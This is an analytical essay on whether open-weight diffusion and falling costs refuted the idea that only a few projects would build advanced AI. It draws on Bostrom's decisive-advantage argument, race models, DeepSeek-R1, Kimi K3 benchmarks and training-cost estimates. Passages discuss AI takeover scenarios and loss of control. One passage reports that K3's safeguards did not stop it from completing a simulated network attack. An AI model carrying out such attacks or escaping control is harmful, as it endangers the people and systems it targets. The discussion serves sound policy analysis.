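# Did the spread of AI capabilities refute the idea that only a few projects would build advanced AI?

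## What the few-projects picture said

The few-projects picture is the assumption that only a handful of organisations would build the most advanced AI, so their choices would largely decide the outcome. Much strategic writing about AI in the 2010s relied on it, and people now disagree about whether it still holds. Anyone can download very capable models, but the strongest ones still come from a few companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking by combined benchmark score from 1 September 2026, in which the top four models are proprietary and the next four are free to download. Three months later, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put one downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best proprietary models and another, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. Some observers think gaps this small mean that the concentration is over. Others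 point to the top four places and the rising cost of holding one.

### Models, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights until the network does its task well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the network with narrower data and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing and a lot of human labour.

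Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* includes an expert estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A single chip doing a million billion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

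Training a model produces a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run and alter the model, and copying the file costs almost nothing compared with training the model. The dispute exists largely because of this difference in cost.

A model is open-weight if its developer has published the file containing its weights. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Downloaders therefore get the finished model without what they would need to make another. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release afterwards. Although anyone can download an open-weight model, running and adapting the largest ones still takes substantial computing power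 and expertise.

A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only through its developer's service, or cannot reach at all. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives Claude and GPT as examples of models available only through a service. The frontier consists of the most capable models in existence at a given date, including models that companies have not released. A follower is a developer whose best model matches what leading models could do some months earlier, and the lag is the length of that delay.

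Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It works even on closed models, because an outsider can collect outputs without seeing the weights.

### The early texts and their uses

The early texts mostly relied on the picture while arguing about something else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might get to dictate the future. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter on this question, a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages suffice for complete world domination. It gains that advantage if its capability runs far enough ahead of everyone else's. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead, which does not seem like enough for world domination. The argument therefore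 also needs the premise that AI may at some point begin to improve explosively. A project that starts improving explosively slightly before the others could then reach superintelligence while the runner-up is still far inferior.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a year before the book. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI turns out well with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. The parameter *e* measures how much teams mind losing, from 0 (they do not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

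If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or full safety where that formula gives more than 1. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams produce one four times in five. Teams choose less safety when they have more rivals because cutting safety hurts a team only if it wins, which happens less often, while the benefit of edging ahead stays the same. Extra teams also raise the danger when every team's capability is public. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect can reverse, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

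Armstrong and colleagues gave a reason for wanting few teams, but they did not assume that there would be few. They recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, which is useful advice only if the teams are few enough to find and persuade.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that if everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in their access to compute and data, and more of them would work close to the leading edge. If the leader needed to stop for six months to make its system safe, it could do so with a long lead. In a tight race, stopping would let a less careful developer overtake it, and a large enough pool of competitors would probably include one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

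Writers drew practical advice from the few-projects picture. *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of Bostrom's pages on collaboration, lists what cooperation between projects should bring, including more safety, slower progress and a fairer division of the gains. Governments might also monitor the leading projects or take them over, which Bostrom expected to be easy with very large projects and hard with small ones that had been secret from the start. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) still compares having one Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human breadth of ability) with having several. It tentatively argues against a single project because that would concentrate too much power.

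The picture had critics from the beginning. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, Paul Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread through the whole world before a small group can exploit them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage cites a similar doubt from the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so a single project could not improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world by working on any one of them.

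### Five claims

Christiano and Hanson argued against the idea that one project could win outright, but their objections don't apply to the idea that only a few projects could compete. The few-projects picture combines several claims, and it helps to give each a name and a test.

| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Only a few organisations can build a model at the leading edge. | More and more independent organisations build such models, including some without exceptional budgets. |
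| Lead | Followers take a long time to match a leading model. | Followers reach the same level before the leader has had time to use its head start. |
| Containment | A capability stays under the control of those who built it. | People whom no builder can cut off have a model with the same capability. |
| Coordination | Agreement among a few developers would suffice to slow or steer the leading edge. | Developers outside such an agreement reach the level that its members are holding back from. |
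| Dominance | One project could pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up or resist. | Rivals keep matching the front-runner's gains as fast as it makes them, even when AI does most of the research. |

The entry test should count only organisations that train leading models, which excludes companies that download a model and build a product on it. Because the leading edge moves, a 2026 model that beats the best model of 2024 is not evidence that its developer has reached the leading edge of 2026.

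A lead should be measured from when a leading model first reaches the level in question, which can be well before the public hears of it. Comparing release dates will understate the lead if the leader held its model back for longer than the follower did. Whether a lead is long enough depends on its intended use. Bostrom's six months of safety work is one standard, but other uses need more time or less.

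Containment fails if outsiders gain the capability by any route. The builder may publish the model's weights, a thief may steal them, or another developer that catches up may train an equally capable model and publish it. It makes sense to judge containment separately for each capability, since fluent writing, for example, may be widely available years before the ability to break into well-defended networks.

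The coordination claim is about whether an agreement would be enough, not whether anyone will sign it. If rival companies refuse to talk to each other, an agreement is unlikely, but the claim could still be true. It would be false if the agreement could not reach a capable developer.

The claim about dominance is the hardest to test because it concerns what could happen. Several years of close competition count against it only a little, because Bostrom's argument concerned a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a race can be close until that period begins.

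Some of the claims can be true while others are false. Suppose only three firms can build a technology first, but everyone can copy it six months later. Entry holds because there are only three builders. Containment fails because after six months the builders control nothing that others lack. Lead holds for any purpose that takes less than six months. Coordination holds only in part, since the three firms can agree to build nothing stronger for others to copy, but they can't recall what is already out. Dominance would require one of the three to do something decisive within the six months.

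The opposite combination is also possible. If fifty organisations each trained a leading model and guarded it well, the entry claim would be false and the containment claim true.

Some authors have held mixed positions of this kind. Bostrom's book argues mainly from lead and dominance, and does not depend on a strong claim about entry. In Grace's summary, a successful AI project might be quite small if most of the needed insights were already public and a small team could put them together. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, accepted that large organisations make most of the progress at the frontier, but said that smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal also doubted that the large organisations could keep their software secret from a determined and well-funded thief. Bergal was therefore disputing lead and containment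 while largely granting that the front-runners were few. Bergal also thought AI much more likely to end in catastrophe if more than a small number of well-resourced actors could build AGI.

### Refuted or weakened

Evidence refutes one of the five claims if it shows that the claim is false, and weakens it if it shows that the claim holds for less time, for fewer capabilities or for more actors than its supporters thought. The entry claim is weaker if the number of organisations at the leading edge grows from three to eight, and false on any reasonable reading of "few" if it grows from three to two hundred. The containment claim is weaker if outsiders get every capability except the newest.

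Whether a shorter lag refutes the claim or only weakens it depends on what the claim was used for. Suppose the lag falls from two years to three months. A company that needs six weeks, say to warn software makers about flaws before other people's models can find them, still has enough of a lead. Bostrom's developer, which needs six months for safety work, is still ahead, but the argument for pausing alone no longer holds. An agreement with the other leading developers might provide the missing three months, but only if no follower outside the agreement could overtake them in that time.

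## The case that diffusion refuted the picture

The best-known case against the few-projects picture is David Sacks's August 2025 post on X. Sacks, a technology investor, was then White House special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the full post, which opens with the claim that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks is referring to one of the strongest versions of the dominance claim, which predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence.

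Sacks makes three observations against the prediction. The leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" (standard tests for comparing models). Companies kept overtaking one another with each new version, which Sacks thinks could not happen if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. Models were also specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, whereas the prediction was that one model would become good at everything.

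Clustering bears mainly on the lead claim. If several companies' best models score about the same, none of them has much time to use a head start, though similar scores can also mean that the tests are too easy to tell the models apart. The overtaking is better evidence, and it bears on dominance. Bostrom's argument requires a front-runner's advantage to help it extend its lead, and a front-runner that keeps losing first place isn't getting much of that help. Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, counted 14 changes at the top of the benchmark rankings in the twelve months to early 2026. Naam adds that no company has shown that a lead in capability, market share or usage speeds up its later progress.

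Specialisation is the weakest of the three. A company whose models are unusually good at coding might pull away from its competitors, since AI research consists largely of writing and testing code.

The rest of the post concerns who gets to use the power of AI. Sacks quotes the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expects a balance of power among many groups of people with their own AI. Sacks also foresees a major role for open models, which bears on containment, because he says they provide 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. Finally, he returns to dominance, arguing that people stay in charge of models because models set no goals of their own and need heavy prompting and repeated checking. This argument has held up worst. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that its model designed and verified a small chip in a single autonomous run of 48 hours. People still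 chose the goal, but they did much less prompting than Sacks had in mind.

Sacks hedged the argument, saying that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might shrink to a few players once the investment boom ended.

An obvious objection is that only a few companies are competing at the top. Sacks's post celebrates "5 major American companies vigorously competing on frontier models", and Naam's 14 changes at the top involved only four companies. Someone who expected in 2014 that a few very well-funded projects would build the most advanced AI, and would race each other closely, could read both authors without changing their mind. Close competition among five rich companies counts against dominance and shortens leads, but it doesn't count against the entry claim. Nor does it count against the coordination claim, because five companies are few enough to make an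 agreement. To refute more of the picture, the view's supporters need to show that organisations outside this group can keep up.

### Why outsiders might keep up

One reason to expect it is commoditisation, in which a product becomes so standard that buyers care only about its price. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) applies the idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. The paper's central claim is that pre-training such models "is not a durable competitive moat", or lasting barrier against rivals.

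Grogan sees signs that each extra dollar spent on training was buying less advantage. By Grogan's figures, training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, GPT-3 a year later $4–5 million, and GPT-4 in 2023 $60–100 million. Yet between GPT-3 and GPT-4, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from about 70% to 86.4%. Other barriers also look low. The training data come mostly from the public internet, and technical reports describe the main methods for saving compute. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply through post-training, by letting it reason for longer before it answers, or by connecting it to search and other tools. Grogan points out that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Customers can easily change suppliers, since anyone can copy a file of weights in minutes and a programmer can switch to a rival's service in an afternoon. Grogan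 concludes that models are becoming interchangeable and that profits will go to companies with private data, established customers and a record of reliability.

The point about shrinking gains is weaker than it looks. A score capped at 100% has to slow down as it nears the top, and the step from 70% to 86.4% removed more than half of the remaining errors. The GPT-5 example shows that OpenAI moved effort from pre-training to post-training, not that it needed little money. Buyers can also treat a product as interchangeable when only a handful of firms can make it, so the argument does not show that there will be many builders. If Grogan is right, building leading models may be a poor business, which could reduce the number of builders.

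A second reason is that knowledge of how to build AI has spread. AI techniques tend to be hard to discover but easy to use once found. Researchers change employers, compare notes at conferences and publish. The range of plausible designs for more general AI has also narrowed enough that competent engineers in many countries can see what to try. On this view, most of those behind the leading edge lack only money and intent. Both obstacles should shrink as computing gets cheaper and the value of AI becomes more obvious, so others would follow even if nobody stole or leaked anything.

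Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had similar models within months, sometimes with several times less compute.

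Such cases are strong evidence against the lead claim, at least against any version that relies on secret methods. They are weaker evidence about entry. "Only money" is a large exception if the sum runs to billions, and supporters of the argument from know-how accept that money is scarce at present. They can answer that the cost of any fixed level of capability keeps falling until many people can afford it. That is a good reason to doubt that any capability will stay contained for decades, but the most advanced systems will be more capable by then.

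### DeepSeek-R1

Two releases strengthened these arguments. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of the first, DeepSeek-R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well. *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (Epoch AI, 2025) compares the two models on the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek quoted results for both. o1 scored higher on six and R1 on five. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still a little better overall, because developers tend to publish tests on which their own models do well. The models differed much more in price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, and OpenAI charged $60.

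R1 became famous for a training cost of under $6 million. Most of that was spent on training DeepSeek-V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took its cluster of 2,048 chips 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours. The whole run therefore took about 2.66 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.3 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Turning V3 into R1 cost much less. Epoch AI estimated $1 million from the published details, and the stages tabulated in *DeepSeek R1*, a technical summary, add up to $294,000.

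Some people in Silicon Valley doubted these numbers. Epoch AI found no sign that DeepSeek had understated them, and thought the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. DeepSeek later looked vindicated when R1 became the first large language model to pass peer review, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*.

The figure is accurate for the chip time used in the runs that produced the model. It leaves out the experiments DeepSeek used to decide what to run, the researchers' pay and the company's general costs. Together these can far exceed the cost of the runs themselves. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* notes that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would not have needed to raise billions if that had been its only cost.

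Much of the excitement came from comparing the $6 million with the wrong number. Grogan compares it with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that leading training runs would cost $5–10 billion by 2025–2026, and calls the thousandfold difference "a structural refutation of the cost narrative". But R1 matched o1, not a model that had cost $5 billion to train. *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives Epoch AI's estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and compares it with what it calls a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 from its earlier model GPT-4o and used relatively little compute in post-training. If the guess is about right, DeepSeek needed a tenth of the compute, which is impressive but far more than a thousandth. Epoch AI adds that people have often overstated how cheap R1 was.

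Even so, R1 seriously weakened the picture. OpenAI's head start in reasoning models lasted months, and afterwards anyone could download a model of about the same quality, so containment failed for that capability. R1 also showed that a company could get close to the leaders without matching their spending, though it did not show that such a company could reach a new capability first.

### Kimi K3

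The second release came closer to the leading models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published its weights under a custom licence. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and uses 104 billion of them for each token. It was by far the largest open-weight model up to then and also the strongest open challenger, although Grogan had written four months earlier that scale was separating from capability.

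Moonshot AI published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot AI wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests models, gave K3 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. K3 came third, level with Opus 4.8 and well ahead of the next open model, GLM-5.2, at 51.

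| Test | Figures from | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long coding tasks) | Moonshot AI | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| FrontierSWE (hard software engineering) | Moonshot AI | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | Moonshot AI | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work with many files, rating) | Artificial Analysis | 1543 | 1574 | 1501 |

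K3's good score on AA-Briefcase deserves some weight because the tasks are private, so developers cannot train on them. However, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) also reports that K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

K3 did worse on subjects that Moonshot AI had left out of its benchmarks. scaling01 noticed that the 35 benchmarks included no serious mathematics and nothing on computer security. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's security skills for their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into working attacks. K3 never reached the most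 serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best US models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 got to step 17 on average and the best US models to step 28.5.

One result in the same assessment favours the diffusion view. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before. The simulated network was small and had no active defenders, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking, and anyone can now download the model. That one success matters more than the average as evidence about containment.

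Within months, Moonshot AI released a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the new model came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It scored 95% on CyberGym-E2E, a security test on which K3 had scored 58%, so the weakness in hacking may have been temporary. It was still weak at scientific work. In Moonshot AI's own comparison on Terminal-Bench Science, it scored 38.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1. By early December the best closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026).

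Supporters of the view can answer the objection about five rich companies by pointing to K3, because its maker, Moonshot AI, is not one of them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai, the maker of GLM, have also released strong open models. More organisations are therefore near the front than Sacks listed, and an agreement among the five American companies would not cover the others. This weakens the coordination claim more than anything in the 2025 post does.

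The effect on entry is smaller. Moonshot AI's K3 finished behind two models that had been on the market for one week and five weeks, which makes the company a very close follower. scaling01 suspects that the true gap is larger, because American companies were holding back stronger models. Even counted generously, the number of serious builders rose from about five to perhaps ten, which weakens the claim that only a few organisations can build advanced AI but doesn't refute it.

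Sacks had seen competition among American companies as healthy, but he saw K3, a Chinese model, as a threat. "This is concerning," he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, and he argued that the United States was hampering itself with bans on data centres and plans for the government to approve new models. Axios adds that US regulators have no direct control over what a Chinese laboratory releases. Supporters and opponents of approval rules can both cite this, but in either case containment no longer depends on American decisions alone.

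### Scenarios without open models

If outsiders can stay this close, forecasts of the next few years should include them. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* criticizes three widely read scenarios for giving them too little attention: *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. All three scenarios treat the near future as a struggle between, or inside, one or two leading laboratories and their governments. *AI 2027* uses the words "open source" once, for something activists talk about. Aschenbrenner discusses open models but expected them to fall behind because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. When the essay criticizing these scenarios appeared in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were only about a year behind.

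In *AI 2027*, developers in 2027 are seriously worried about losing control of their best models. If open models are a year behind, anyone could download an equally capable one in 2028, and some people would run it without safeguards or deliberately let it act on its own. It is hard to see why a system that worried its developers so much in 2027 would not be worth mentioning a year later, when anyone could run it. The problem is worse in the version where the leading developers slow down to make their systems safe, because dangers that need less capability, such as help with making a virus, would grow during the wait for a safe superintelligence that might guard against them.

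Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the team had thought about this a little. He suggested that a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of February 2027's leading model at some point in 2028. By then, in the scenario, an army of superintelligences would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably discover a terrorist group that was building a weapon, and could limit the harm if they failed to stop it. On this view, a year is already a long time in AI, and in an intelligence explosion a project that was a year behind would be irrelevant. Kokotajlo was not confident of this and invited the essay's author to write an alternative scenario.

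Both sides accept that containment fails after about a year. They disagree about whether the leaders will have advanced far enough by then for the failure not to matter. The complaint is right if progress stays near its present speed, because a year-old model would still be dangerous when everyone had it. Kokotajlo's answer holds only if progress is explosive and the leaders have put their new systems to work on defence in time. K3 trailed the leaders by much less than the year both sides assumed. That strengthens the complaint but does not settle the dispute, since in a fast enough explosion the leaders could still get far ahead in a few months.

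### Falling prices

The last piece of evidence is the fall in prices. In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes an index of the price of using language models over the internet. The index adjusts for quality, so it tracks the price of a given level of performance. It fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, halving roughly every year. Naam cites falls of up to a hundredfold in less than a year, but the OECD figure is a better guide to the market as a whole.

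Over the same period, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. The OECD also counts the developers that offer the best performance available at some price. Their number rose from two to eight in about three years, though they usually kept their place for only a few months. This count includes companies that are nowhere near the leading edge, because a cheap and fairly weak model can qualify if nothing better costs as little, so it is not direct evidence against the entry claim. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few sellers dominate it. It also warns that AI agents use so many more tokens per task that a user's total bill can rise while the price per token falls.

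Falling prices show that capabilities reach more users. They are weaker evidence about who controls those capabilities, because a company that sells cheap access through its own service can still cut a customer off. Only a downloaded model removes that power, and the price evidence for open models is mixed. Sacks's estimate of 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost was close for some of them. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open models in April scored 54, against 60 for GPT-5.5. In July, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and cost 4 cents per test task, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04. But K3, the open model that came nearest to the leaders, cost 94 cents. Moonshot AI charged $15 per million tokens of output for K3, up from $4 for its predecessor, K2.6. It lowered the price to $10 with K3.1 Pro, still two and a half times the price of K2.6.

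## The case that costs still confine the leading edge to a few

Building a model better than any in existence keeps getting more expensive, because the leading developers use far more computing for each generation than for the last. This is true even though matching an existing model gets cheaper every year as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. On this view, K3 shows that several companies can reach the frontier of a few months ago, but only a few can raise enough money to reach the next one first.

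Staying a fixed distance behind the leader also gets more expensive, which makes the argument stronger than it looks. Suppose the best model of 2026 cost $1 billion, each year's best model costs 2.4 times as much as the last, and matching a model a year later costs a third of its original price. A follower that stays a year behind would pay about $330 million in 2027 and $800 million in 2028, so its costs would grow as fast as the leader's. A company with a fixed budget would fall further behind every year, even though each model kept getting cheaper to match. The one-third figure is invented, but any steady rate of decline gives the same result.

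Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, expected that by 2027 only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for the largest training runs. They thought having few developers could make it easier to agree on responsible development, though they worried about the lack of public oversight. The argument from cost therefore supports the entry claim and, to a lesser degree, the coordination claim. It does not support the containment claim, because a model's weights are no harder to copy when the model cost more to train.

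### Four kinds of cost

Figures for the cost of leading AI range from millions to hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because people count different things. Some count only the final training run, the long computation that produces the finished model. Others count the full cost of developing the model, which also includes experiments, failed attempts, testing and researchers' pay. Others count the capital cost of a cluster, which is the price of the chips and the building that houses them, though the cluster can be used for years after the run. Still others count a company's yearly spending on compute, which covers all its models and includes inference, the work of answering customers' questions.

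For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, Cottier and colleagues put the final training run at $40 million and the hardware used over the whole development at $90 million, excluding staff pay. Buying that hardware outright would have cost $800 million. Comparing the cost of one company's final run with the price of another company's cluster can easily give an answer that is wrong by a factor of 20.

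### Estimating the cost of a training run

Chips outlast the run they are bought for, so charging a model for their full price would be too harsh. Cottier and colleagues charged it only for the value the hardware lost during training. They started with the price of the chips and servers and added about 23% for the network that connects them. Because newer chips do more work per dollar, they assumed that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after each year. The charge for a run is then roughly

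value at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,

where the value is per chip, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the value drains away.

Hypothetical timings illustrate how $800 million of hardware can result in a cost of about $40 million for one run. Hardware bought for $800 million two years before a run would be worth about $420 million when the run began, and a 100-day run would use up about $37 million of that. The researchers then added the cost of electricity, which averaged 9% of the total. They calculated it from the chips' power consumption and local energy prices.

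As a check, they also priced each run as if the developer had rented the chips from a cloud company. Costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate. They expected the higher costs, since large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals.

For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, they also estimated the full cost of development. They assumed that experiments and failed attempts brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final training run. They estimated staff costs from the number of people credited on each model and the share of their time it took. These costs, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total. Both assumptions are rough. OpenAI credited 284 people on GPT-4, and they assumed each had spent somewhere between 5% and 80% of full-time hours on it.

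Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The factor was about three when they left out models trained on Google's own chips, which Google does not sell and whose cost they had to estimate.

People sometimes quote a faster rate, 3.5 times a year, for the period since 2020. Over the three and three-quarter years from March 2023 to December 2026, GPT-4's $40 million cost would grow about 27-fold, to $1.1 billion, at 2.4 times a year. At 3.5 times a year, it would grow about 110-fold, to $4.4 billion. The two ends of the confidence interval around the slower rate give $540 million and $2.2 billion.

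Other evidence fits the slower rate better. For the end of 2025, the slower rate gives a cost of about $460 million for the final training run alone, and the faster rate gives $1.3 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, puts the cost of developing a whole system in the hundreds of millions. Even the slower rate is a little high for that, since experiments and staff pay would add to the cost of the final run.

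As another rough check, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $150 million at the price per operation that DeepSeek paid for R1. The largest runs of 2025 were probably bigger, and few developers are as thrifty as DeepSeek, so a reasonable guess is that those runs cost a few hundred million dollars each.

Industry leaders have given higher numbers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year. At either growth rate, GPT-4's successors would have cost well under $300 million at that point, and Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost tens of millions. Either some other company was spending far ahead of the trend or Amodei's forecast was too high. It is safer to treat the billion-dollar run as a projection that may well have come true by now than as a measured fact.

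### Research, clusters and yearly bills

The other costs are easier to find, because companies report them to investors or borrow money to pay them. Using company projections reported by The Information, Epoch AI estimates that compute for research and training made up $4.1 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in spending for 2025. This covers several models and experiments for models not yet built, so it overstates the cost of any one model. But a newcomer can't buy just one model's share of the research, because it has to find out for itself what works or learn it from somebody else.

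Final training runs are a small part of this work. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

Clusters now cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the debt behind one group of projects for Anthropic. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres that can supply 1.43 gigawatts to computers. Adding the debt per gigawatt for the chips and for the data centres gives roughly $45 billion. Gemini Ultra, one of the largest models of 2023, needed an estimated 35 megawatts,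 about a thirtieth of a gigawatt.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of buying the hardware behind leading models grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that cost kept growing at the same rate from GPT-4's $800 million, it would reach about $25 billion by the end of 2026, which is not far from the sums in Anthropic's deals. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic will also use the chips to serve customers.

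Yearly bills are of a similar size. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) puts the third-quarter figure at 58% of the company's revenue.

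| Cost | GPT-4 | Latest figure | Already in the billions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $40 million | $1.1–4.4 billion in December 2026, extrapolated from GPT-4 | Only by projection |
| Whole development of one model | Over $100 million | Hundreds of millions (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) | Not on this estimate, though a leading company's yearly research bill is |
| Capital cost of a cluster | $800 million for the hardware | About $45 billion per gigawatt, including buildings | Yes |
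| Company's yearly compute spending | | $50 billion planned by OpenAI for 2026; about $40 billion a year at Anthropic's recent rate | Yes |

Training one good model therefore costs an outsider much less than competing with OpenAI year after year. The argument that only a few projects will build advanced AI is much stronger when applied to sustained competition.

### Who holds the compute

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power). With xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. These five developers have the most compute, but not necessarily the best models.

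In September, Epoch AI published newer estimates for the same date, with ranges. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
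| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

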